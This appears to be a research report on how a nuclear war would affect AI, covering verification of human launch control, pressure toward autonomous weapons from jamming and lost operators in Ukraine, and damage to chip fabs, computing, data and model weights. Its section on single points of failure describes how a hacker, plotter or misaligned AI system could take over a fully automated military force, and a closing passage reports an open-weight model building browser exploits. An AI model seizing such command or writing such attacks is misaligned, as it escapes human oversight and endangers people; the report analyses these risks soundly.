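The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no way to verify that humans control each other's launch decisions. Inspectors could watch officers in an exercise receive an order, check its codes and turn their keys. This would show that humans can carry out a launch, but not whether the hosts had switched off a separate automatic launch system for the visit. To rule that out, inspectors would need to read the software and trace its connections, which would expose weaknesses that nuclear states want to hide. Inspecting a console also would not show whether its operator exercises independent judgment or always accepts the machine's recommendations.

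States have made promises of this kind before. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations a little but would have given no protection in a crisis. A government is more likely to keep a promise of human control if it has its own reasons to do so, as the United States does while it trusts its submarines and officers. The United States, Britain, France and China have each affirmed human control in some form. Russia, which has Perimeter, joined none of their statements.

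Governments can take some useful steps without verification. For example, the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026 might let one side explain a malfunction before the other mistook it for preparation for war. This would work only if officials admitted an embarrassing failure to a rival within minutes and the rival believed them.

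## Whether a nuclear exchange would push armies towards autonomous weapons

One argument is that a nuclear war would make autonomous weapons much more useful to the surviving armies, because these weapons need neither an operator nor a radio link. Nuclear explosions would disable the radio links, satellites and command posts through which people control weapons at a distance, and would kill many trained operators. Fallout would make some ground too dangerous for troops. Governments that had just lost cities might also care less about keeping a person in charge of each attack.

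Nobody seems to have worked this argument out in detail. There is evidence for some of its premises, but the conclusion about what armies would do after a nuclear war is an inference.

### How strong each link is

The best evidence is for the loss of communications. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that drives strong currents through wires, put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. The explosion also left radiation in space that disabled several satellites. Nuclear explosions also ionise the air, which can block some radio signals for minutes or hours.

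*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says autonomy has real value in places without communications. It adds that current AI's fragility is also most dangerous there, because no person can step in when the software fails. In war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, players who feared losing command and control often wanted to automate nuclear launch itself, according to RSN's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*.

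There is some evidence that a shortage of people has a similar effect. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine is short of soldiers and is therefore building autonomy into drones and ground robots so that one operator can run several at once. But these systems still require an operator, and an army can train a small-drone pilot in weeks. Losing trained people would matter more for aircraft and air defences, whose crews take years to replace.

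Fallout gives armies a reason to send machines instead of soldiers, but only a weak reason to make those machines autonomous. A person in a shelter can steer a machine by radio or cable, so autonomy helps only where those links have failed too. The danger also fades quickly. By a common rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A level of 1,000 units after one hour would fall to 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. Machines can also fail where radiation is strongest. In 1986 a West German robot broke down almost at once on the roof of the Chernobyl power station, and the Soviet authorities sent more than 3,000 soldiers to clear the debris by hand, each working for a minute or two.

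The claim that restraint would weaken is guesswork. It depends on what survivors blame for the war and on whether they expect another one.

### What jamming did to drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a test of the communications link, because both armies jam radio and satellite signals along the front. Most small attack drones carry a camera, and a pilot some kilometres away steers by watching the video. A jammer near the target can drown out the pilot's signal because radio power falls with the square of distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times stronger. Pilots therefore tend to lose control just before impact.

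The usual remedy is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks it and steers towards it alone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank in March 2025, reported that software could by then recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and from 2 kilometres in the best conditions. It also reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs one or two drones for each success instead of five to ten. The standard for success is loose, though, since Ukrainian forces expected only that these drones would strike within a "reasonable radius".

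A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked is not autonomous in the sense of choosing whom to attack. In June 2026 Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, wrote that people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand for all but the last stretch of the flight, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer for Ukraine's National Guard called the current stage "task-level autonomy". In September UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

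*Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Russia began developing such systems in 2023, and some of its designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, but the drones that struck Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets. According to *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026), Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for targets by itself using a computer module from the American company Nvidia.

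Jamming has also led armies to solutions that leave people in control. Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Their share of the drones it uses has risen from about a fifth to 70 per cent, Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%*. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attributes the improved accuracy of Russian guided bombs in 2026, despite Ukrainian jamming, to better satellite navigation. Russia's long-range Geran drones can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, as Murdoch (2026) describes in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

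These methods would not all work equally well after a nuclear exchange:

| Answer to jamming | Who chooses the target | Likely use after a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | The pilot, throughout the flight | Good at short range, if trained pilots survive |
| Better satellite navigation | People, before launch | Good only while the satellites work |
| Stored images of the ground | People, before launch | Poor where fire, smoke or snow has changed the view |
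| Terminal guidance | The pilot, before the link fails | Limited, because the drone needs a link for most of the flight |
| Search and selection on board | The drone | Good without links or pilots, but with more mistakes in unfamiliar scenes |

The first four rows show why Ukraine only partly supports the argument. Jamming there created strong demand for drones that keep working without a radio link, but commanders met much of that demand without letting drones choose targets. A nuclear war that destroyed satellites, pilots and radio networks together would remove most of the alternatives to autonomy. It would also remove some of what made autonomy possible in Ukraine, including working factories, imported parts and a steady supply of combat video. CSIS notes that target-recognition models need continuous updates from the battlefield to stay accurate.

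### How much pressure exists without a nuclear war

Armies are already moving towards autonomous weapons in peacetime and in conventional wars. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke's book chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk cites a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without an operator. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says drones now account for over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes and wants an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Most of those drones still have pilots, but a software update could make many of them more autonomous.

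On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic weapons across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have some of the powers of a separate service. A team called Project Agincourt will spend the next year preparing for the command, linking soldiers directly with engineers and entrepreneurs. The services are also creating career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the war in Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, rather than showing that one type of drone wins wars.

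The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology as it tries to triple its spending on autonomous warfare, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). It says it has already sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026). The planned Autonomous Warfare Command still needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects all of Defense Secretary Hegseth's initiatives to face a long process.

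The more armies automate in peacetime, the less a nuclear war can add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of a country's strike drones will choose their own targets in 2040 if it has fought a nuclear war. The war accounts for 70 percentage points of that if the figure would otherwise have been 20 per cent, but only 10 points if it would have been 80 per cent. The Autonomous Warfare Command makes a high peacetime figure more likely for the United States. But peacetime automation also means that armies would have more of these weapons in stock if a nuclear war began.

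### Why a nuclear war might have the opposite effect

An electromagnetic pulse might destroy the drones as well as the radio links. It is uncertain how many would fail, but small machines are less vulnerable because the pulse does most of its damage through long wires. A US commission exposed 37 cars to simulated pulses for a report published in 2008. Engines stopped in three of the running cars, and cars that were switched off showed no effects. Modern drones contain more delicate electronics than those cars did, but an unpowered drone in a metal container would probably survive. The power grid that charges its battery is more exposed because it has thousands of kilometres of wire.

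Supplies would be a bigger problem. Drones need chips, cameras, lithium batteries and motors with strong magnets, and China makes a large share of most of these, though not of the chips. A war that destroyed Chinese industry or stopped long-distance trade would force armies elsewhere to ration what they had. If industrial society collapsed, a government might have very few working factories and many hungry people willing to serve as soldiers in return for food, so it could recruit infantry more easily than it could build robots.

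Survivors might also turn against autonomous weapons. After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons. Germany, Britain and the United States all kept large stocks in the Second World War but did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. But Italy had used it in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate with gas. So the restraint may have depended on fear of retaliation as well as revulsion.

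A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to keep than a ban on gas, because everyone on a battlefield can tell when an enemy has used gas, while a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one with a pilot. Support for a ban would also depend on what people thought had gone wrong in the nuclear war. They might want machines kept away from weapons of every kind if they believed faulty AI had caused the war, but might want weapons that can fight without human contact if they thought they had lost because their communications failed.

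### How many drones an army could build

Even if governments wanted autonomous weapons, a limited supply would restrict the harm they could do. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They conclude that swarms of small armed drones are unlikely to cause one in the near term because nuclear weapons are a cheaper way to kill that many people and nobody makes enough suitable drones.

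Their cost comparison starts from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's estimate that a tiny anti-personnel drone might cost $100. If half of the drones succeeded, 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones, or $20 million, which Aguirre doubled to $40 million to cover delivery. A North Korean nuclear warhead costs an estimated $18 million to $53 million. The small attack drones used in Ukraine cost about $400 or more each, which would raise the total, including delivery, to at least $160 million.

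The production figures have gone out of date much faster. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. In August 2026 Ukraine was using more than 300 long-range drones a day against Russia, and President Zelensky wanted 1,000 a day, according to Kryzhanivska's August issue of *Ukraine Drone Brief*. At the lower rate, Ukraine uses 2,000 in a week. Jane's was probably counting larger, reusable aircraft, so the comparison exaggerates the error, but the number of small drones has also grown. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025, more than twice the 2 million needed to cause a million casualties on Aguirre's assumptions.

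Production is therefore no longer the obstacle it was when they wrote. The assumed success rate is now the weaker part of the calculation, because both sides in Ukraine launch millions of small drones a year but kill far fewer people. Soldiers take cover, use nets and shoot back. Defences against larger drones have also improved. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine developed interceptor drones as Russia stepped up its attacks. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine now stops more than half of Russia's jet-powered drones. It also cites Zelensky as saying that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

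Maas and colleagues also report that Alexey Turchin thinks drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if advanced AI arrives late, drones become extremely cheap (perhaps less than a dollar each), defences fall behind, and militaries adopt swarms as a strategic weapon. Even then, he thinks swarms might contribute to a collapse of civilisation but would be unlikely to threaten human existence. A nuclear war might delay advanced AI, lead militaries to adopt swarms, and weaken air defences. But it would make very cheap drones much less likely, because they depend on mass production and trade that the war would damage.

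### The first weeks and the years after

In the first weeks after an exchange, armies would fight with the weapons they already had. Nobody could design, test and build a new autonomous weapon in that time, since Russia took about three years to reach its present systems with its industry intact. But if a weapon already had a mode that let it choose targets, commanders could switch it on, or lift a rule that required approval for each attack. The pressure to do so would be greatest then, because broken communications, missing staff and fresh fallout would all come at once.

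Stocks would limit how long this lasted. An army with 10,000 long-range drones that used 300 a day would run out in about 33 days. Mistakes would also be common. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI weapons may perform worse in environments they were not designed for. A drone trained on tanks in open fields might face burnt-out suburbs, columns of refugees in army trucks and soldiers trying to surrender.

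Weapons that have lost contact with their commanders could also undermine a ceasefire. A drone with a one-hour battery would soon run out of power, but a sentry gun or a loitering system that recharges itself might keep attacking after both governments had agreed to stop, because nobody could call it off. The other side could easily mistake such an attack for a deliberate violation. Engineers could reduce this danger by making weapons shut down after a fixed time unless they received a valid order to continue, although a commander who expected to lose contact would want that time to be long.

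Over the following years, the practical need for autonomous weapons would fall as engineers repaired some radio networks, fallout decayed and armies trained new operators. Fear of another war could still keep demand high, but governments' ability to meet it would depend on their industry. After a limited exchange between India and Pakistan, the United States and China would still have their factories and would have a new reason for alarm. But their own communications would still work, so they would have little more practical need for autonomy than before. A great-power war would create a greater need but leave fewer factories to meet it. A power that kept some of its industry while its rivals lost theirs would have the best chance of building a large autonomous force, and other countries might all be too weak to oppose it.

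### A single point of failure

Large autonomous forces would be dangerous however many people each drone could kill, because they could carry out a bad order from the top that human officers and soldiers might have delayed or stopped. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) points out that an order in today's armies passes through many people before anyone acts on it. Officers and soldiers normally obey, but they can question an order that makes no sense on the ground, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly illegal.

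Machines that always obey would remove this protection. Torges sees the process starting with combat aircraft, where one crewed plane directs several autonomous drones that replace human wingmen who could have hesitated. A lead drone might next take a general order, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divide the work among a swarm. If higher layers of command were also automated, one person might eventually command an entire force that carried out any order. A hacker, a plotter inside the government or a misaligned AI system that took over that person's position would then control the whole force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that people planning a coup could build autonomous weapons without human workers who might expose them.

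The danger grows as fewer people control a decisive share of the force, so it begins well before all soldiers are replaced. Torges also thinks this concentration could happen unintentionally, since a country may feel forced to automate if its rival does. Nuclear states have long had to manage overwhelming force controlled by a few people, and Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from their experience.

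**Integrity of command** means that weapons act only on genuine orders, which they check with cryptographic codes. This safeguard would survive a war better than most, since a weapon can check a code without contacting anyone. But the people who hold the codes may die. Giving codes to more officers in advance would reduce that danger but, like nuclear pre-delegation, would make unauthorised use easier. Torges expects commanders to favour this safeguard because it protects their control.

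**Containment** limits how much of the force any one command post can control, so that one failure doesn't affect the whole force. As with warning sensors, this works only if the posts are independent. An attacker who finds a flaw in one post's software could take over every post that runs it. A nuclear war would impose a crude form of containment by cutting the links between units, so that nobody could seize them all at once. Rebuilding could undo this, because a poor country with one working factory and one surviving team of programmers would probably put the same software in every weapon.

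**Soundness of command** is a check on the orders themselves. It might require a second authority to agree before the force acts, or let subordinates refuse an order on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges says leaders, who usually have to consent to this check, often resist it because it limits their own power. It is also the check least likely to survive a nuclear war. The second authority might be dead or out of reach, courts and parliaments might not be meeting, and a leader could present any delay as a danger to the nation. Software that refuses illegal orders could outlast those institutions, but only if a government had installed it before the war and nobody with access to the code removed it.

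## What a nuclear war would do to chips, computing and data

Armies and AI developers would need chips after a nuclear war but might not be able to replace the ones they had. Chip factories depend on so many outside supplies that a war could shut one down without damaging it.

### How an undamaged fab can stop

An advanced chip spends about three months in a fab. Machines lay thin films on a disc of silicon called a wafer, print a pattern on each film, etch away part of it, and repeat, for more than a thousand steps in all. A fault at almost any step can ruin the wafer, so the fab needs all its machines, materials and staff at the same time.

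The hardest machines to replace are those that print the finest patterns on chips, and only ASML makes them. They use extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by firing a laser at drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The lasers and mirrors come from Germany and the light source from California. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024. They also need spare parts and regular servicing by ASML's engineers, so a fab in a country that escaped the war would gradually lose the use of its machines if European industry stopped.

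Materials come from almost as few places. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coatings for advanced chips and more than half of the world's silicon wafers. An impurity of a few parts per billion can spoil a batch, so a fab can't switch to ordinary industrial chemicals.

Fabs also need constant power. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay on how chip progress might stall, puts one plant's demand at 55 to 65 megawatts, and the largest plants now need several times as much. When a winter storm crippled the Texas grid in February 2021, Samsung had to shut its Austin fab. The worst of the blackout lasted days, but the fab took more than a month to recover, and Samsung said the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers. With recovery that slow, a similar fab might never finish a wafer if a post-war grid failed once a month.

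Chipmaking skills are harder to move than equipment. Engineers adjust thousands of settings until most of the chips on each wafer work, and they learn much of how to do this from colleagues. In 2023, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a delay to its first Arizona fab because it could not find enough workers skilled at installing the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

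A damaged fab can recover quickly with enough help. The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 badly damaged a fab belonging to Renesas, which makes chips for cars. Its customers and suppliers sent up to 2,500 people a day to help, and production restarted in under three months. But Japan was at peace, and every supplier abroad was still working.

### Who makes the most advanced chips

Manara Magazine's *Silicon Casualties* repeats a common estimate that Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, but the share depends on what counts as advanced. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2022 Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity for processors below "10 nanometres" and South Korea had the other 31 per cent. (Nanometre figures label generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) They forecast that by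 2032 Taiwan's share would fall to 47 per cent and the American share would rise from almost nothing to 28 per cent.

That shift has begun. By late 2025 TSMC's first Arizona fab was making 4-nanometre chips, including some for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and TSMC planned 3-nanometre production there for 2027. Intel had started making its newest generation of chips in Arizona. Samsung was still preparing a fab in Texas, and the Japanese company Rapidus had built trial 2-nanometre circuits and hoped to mass-produce them in 2027. China's SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, at a higher cost per working chip.

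These fabs are less independent than their locations suggest. In 2025, AI chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. South Korean companies make most of that memory. New American fabs therefore protect the chip supply well against an earthquake in Taiwan, but less well against a war that involves both countries or cuts the routes between them.

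### The helium shock of 2026

The war with Iran tested what happens when chipmakers suddenly lose a material they cannot replace, in this case helium. Fabs blow it over the back of a wafer during etching because it carries heat away quickly and keeps the temperature even. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar produced about 30 per cent of the world's supply.

Qatar stopped production on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reported that analysts were alarmed because liquid helium warms up and escapes from its insulated containers after only 35 to 48 days, and about 200 of these containers, worth $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East. South Korea bought about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar. Taiwan's chipmakers were even more exposed because they got nearly 88 per cent of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025,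 up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. In March the consultant Phil Kornbluth told The National (2026) that other sources could replace only about half of the lost supply.

Chip production held up despite the helium supply shock. In April, Oxford Economics saw no immediate threat in *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026). By late June, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that large chipmakers in Taiwan and Europe had seen no significant effect. Chipmakers had long-term contracts and stocks on site, and storage caverns held more helium than chipmakers use in a year. Helium is also a tiny part of a chip's cost, so chipmakers could outbid almost all other buyers.

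Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium. If 30 per cent of supply disappeared and nothing replaced it, the remaining 70 per cent would still be almost three times what they need, so they would have enough if suppliers served them first. Kornbluth told Chan that suppliers do put chipmaking and medicine first.

Supply routes changed within months. The US became the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, while China temporarily banned exports (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Russia had restricted its exports in April. In October, with Qatari exports still severely reduced, the US added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Two weeks later, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant closing, although one supplier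 to a Minnesota chipmaker had cut its allocations (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

Fabs can therefore survive the loss of a large supplier if the rest of the world keeps trading. This gives some reason to expect them to survive a limited nuclear exchange, but much less reason to expect them to survive a great-power war, which would threaten the helium stores and shipping routes that chipmakers relied on in 2026. The largest helium caverns are in the United States, Germany and Russia, and the replacement gas crossed the Pacific. Countries might also ban helium exports, as two big ones did during a fairly mild shortage.

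### Would losing Taiwan cost 15 years?

In 2022, people on internet forums claimed that if a war or embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The claim is still worth testing because a nuclear war over Taiwan might well destroy that industry.

The claim is far too strong if "output" means the number of wafers, because Taiwan has about a fifth of world capacity, and most of the rest makes older chips for cars, appliances and machinery. It also fails if "output" means quality, as long as fabs elsewhere keep running. The best chips of the early 2000s belonged to the 130-nanometre generation, and Intel and Samsung now make chips many generations newer outside Taiwan.

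The loss of AI chip output would be enormous, but output has grown so fast recently that the loss would not set it back very far. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an estimate for the research group Epoch AI. If losing Taiwan removed 90 per cent of that computing power, sales would return to their level of about two and a half years earlier, since 2.5 to the power of 2.5 is close to ten. Most of the harm would come from sales staying low afterwards.

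The early-2000s figure makes sense only if fabs elsewhere stop as well. Defenders of the claim argued that Intel and Samsung could not run without Taiwanese inputs, which would take years to replace. This is possible, but the helium shock suggests that rich companies find substitutes faster than outsiders expect. Chipmakers also got by on stockpiles and other suppliers in 2022, when Russia's invasion stopped two Ukrainian companies that had made about half of the world's chip-grade neon.

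If only Taiwan were lost and many of its engineers escaped, five to ten years seems a reasonable guess for regaining the lost output of advanced chips. TSMC needed about three and a half years to go from breaking ground in Arizona to volume production, with its Taiwanese engineers available to help. If a war destroyed 200 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines (an invented number), ASML would need about four and a half years to replace them at its 2024 rate, even if it sold to nobody else. Some of this work could happen in parallel, but new teams would also have to learn to get good yields. If the war also destroyed Dutch lithography or Korean memory production, 15 years would not be a pessimistic guess.

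The fallback would be older technology. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers for the 130-nanometre generation but only five for the newest at the time. A badly damaged world would find it much easier to restart the older kind of plant, whose chips can run radios, vehicles and hospitals but would be useless for training a large AI model.

### Blast, pulse, electricity and trade

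A war could damage computing in four ways, and they differ in how far they reach and how long they last.

**Blast** destroys whatever is close. A fab is unusually delicate because vibration can misalign its machines and dust from a cracked wall can contaminate its clean rooms. Data centres are sturdier and more spread out, but they are becoming larger targets. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Manara Magazine describes how Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a conventional war in March 2026, interrupting banking and business software across the region.

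The **electromagnetic pulse** from a nuclear weapon reaches much further if the weapon explodes above the atmosphere than if it explodes near the ground, where the pulse is strong only nearby. The first part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and enters electronics through their cables. A later part lasts for minutes and drives currents through long power lines, which can overheat transformers. A Soviet test over Kazakhstan in October 1962 disabled about 570 kilometres of telephone line and reportedly started a fire in a power station.

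Experts disagree about how much damage a high-altitude nuclear explosion would do to a modern grid. The Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that one explosion could black out a region of several states but would probably destroy few large transformers. A commission set up by Congress had warned of much wider and longer blackouts. The difference matters because a large transformer can take two years or more to replace even in peacetime. Chips in a box would probably survive. Running servers are harder to judge because steel racks and power filters protect them but long cables connect them to the outside, and there seems to be no public test on a full-scale AI data centre.

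**Lost electricity** would idle more chips than the electromagnetic pulse would destroy. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, roughly as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Backup generators could not replace that supply for long, because a 100-megawatt site would burn about 650,000 litres of diesel a day, or some twenty road tankers, while hospitals and farms needed the same fuel. The idled chips could run again once the grid recovered.

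**Lost trade** would harm data centres slowly, as they need replacement chips, fans, drives and cables over a period of years. It would harm fabs quickly because they need deliveries every week.

| | Limited exchange in South Asia | Great-power war | Collapse of industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast | Misses the main fabs and data centres | Destroys some main centres; others survive | Matters less than the other losses |
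| Electromagnetic pulse | Local, unless a weapon explodes at high altitude | Possible blackouts across large parts of a continent | Damages some surviving equipment |
| Lost electricity | Fuel shortages in countries that import energy | Weeks to years, depending on the region | No reliable grid; perhaps a few local hydroelectric plants |
| Lost trade | Delays, higher prices and export bans | No region has a complete supply chain | Almost no long-distance trade |

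Even the mildest of these wars, an exchange between India and Pakistan, could disrupt Taiwan's fuel supply. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and keeps less than two weeks of liquefied natural gas in reserve. About a third of its liquefied natural gas normally comes from Qatar, according to Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure*, on ships that pass close to India. Losing these shipments could disrupt Taiwan's fabs, at least until it found another route or supplier. India also has about a fifth of the world's chip designers. Losing them would delay new designs, though it would not stop any fab.

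In a great-power war, the United States could lose the most computing because it has the most. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The United States has plenty of natural gas, so its surviving data centres might get power back sooner than those in East Asia. Europe has little AI computing, but losing its lithography industry would slow every advanced fab. Countries in the southern hemisphere might keep their grids and universities but would have no leading fabs and few large data centres.

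### How much computing power would survive

If sales of computing power have always grown 2.5-fold a year, the total ever sold equals 1 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 1.1, years of sales at the current rate. The true figure is somewhat lower, because sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and some old chips have failed. Fabs that kept producing at the current rate would therefore make as much computing power as the whole existing stock in about a year.

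That makes losing the fabs very costly compared with staying on trend. Suppose that half of all AI chips survive a war, 10 per cent of the survivors fail each year, and nobody makes any more. Without the war, the stock would grow at the same rate as sales. (Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest yearly growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold, so this is a fair approximation.)

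| Years after the war | Surviving stock (pre-war = 1) | Stock without the war | Survivors as a share of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2.5 | about 1/6 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 6.3 | about 1/15 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 15.6 | about 1/43 |

Most of that gap comes from lost growth, which accounts for a factor of 15.6, while destroyed and broken chips account for a factor of 2.7. Even if every chip had survived the war and then failed at the same rate, the world would have about a twenty-first of the trend level after three years. The result depends on 2.5-fold growth continuing, and Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, though they are not statistically significant.

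The assumed failure rate is realistic for well-maintained chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory caused about 220 interruptions in 54 days. That is a yearly rate of around 9 per cent, although not every such fault destroys a chip. After a war, dirty air, unstable power and missing spare parts would raise the rate.

Falling behind the trend would not necessarily mean losing the ability to build AI. A large training run might take 10^26 operations. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, does useful work perhaps 40 per cent of the time during training, so it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Finishing the run in that time would take about 29,000 chips, which would draw roughly 40 megawatts including cooling.

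There are far more chips than that. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world stock at 15 million as of January 2026, and 29,000 chips are about 0.2 per cent of it. More recently, Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimated that Google's custom AI chips alone added the equivalent of 2 million H100s in a single quarter. On the January figure, the stock left after three years in the example above could support almost 190 such runs at once. Even if the United States and China lost all their chips, the remaining 18 per cent could support about 90. These totals ignore geography. A run normally needs its chips in one place with very fast links between them, so survivors would have to gather many of them by truck.

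A training run of 10^26 operations is also enough to produce a very capable model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

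Losing the fabs would therefore slow AI's growth much more than it would reduce existing ability, as long as enough power and staff remained. Ability might even keep improving for a while. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had cut the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, and better models 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 6.7-fold in three. After three more years of progress at that rate, a chip stock at 36 per cent of its pre-war size could do as much as 2.4 times the pre-war stock could have done with pre-war methods.

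That calculation is probably too optimistic for a damaged world, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use the same chips. A final training run is only a small part of a company's research computing, and millions of people use the chips to run finished models. Governments would want some of the chips for weapons. A training run that takes a thousand specialists in peacetime would be hard to repeat with fifty of them scattered across a continent. In a collapse, the calculation hardly applies, because there would be no steady 40 megawatts of power.

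### Text, weights and new human data

Existing text is the easiest part of AI to save. One widely used public collection of cleaned web text contains about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and takes up about 45 terabytes, which fits on three large hard disks. Universities and companies in many countries hold copies. An electromagnetic pulse would not erase a hard disk's magnetic surface, though it could ruin the electronics of a drive that was plugged in. Long storage is a bigger danger. Solid-state drives can start to lose data after a year or so without power, while good magnetic tape can last for decades if someone keeps a working machine to read it. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public code in a mine in Svalbard on film, which keeps data without power.

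Carefully selected training data is much less likely to survive. Patel and Han's results suggest that selecting and cleaning text has contributed more to recent progress than better model designs have. AI companies keep their best collections secret, so fewer copies exist, and some of the people who know how to rebuild them might be dead.

A trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are expensive to produce but take up little storage. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each can hold and run it, using about as much electricity as five kettles. An existing model could therefore run almost anywhere that had one good server and a generator.

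Which models survived would depend partly on how their makers had released them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so thousands of copies exist around the world. Companies guard the weights of their most capable models against theft and keep few copies, so those models would be easier to lose. Survivors might be left with models some months behind the most capable ones, but these can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

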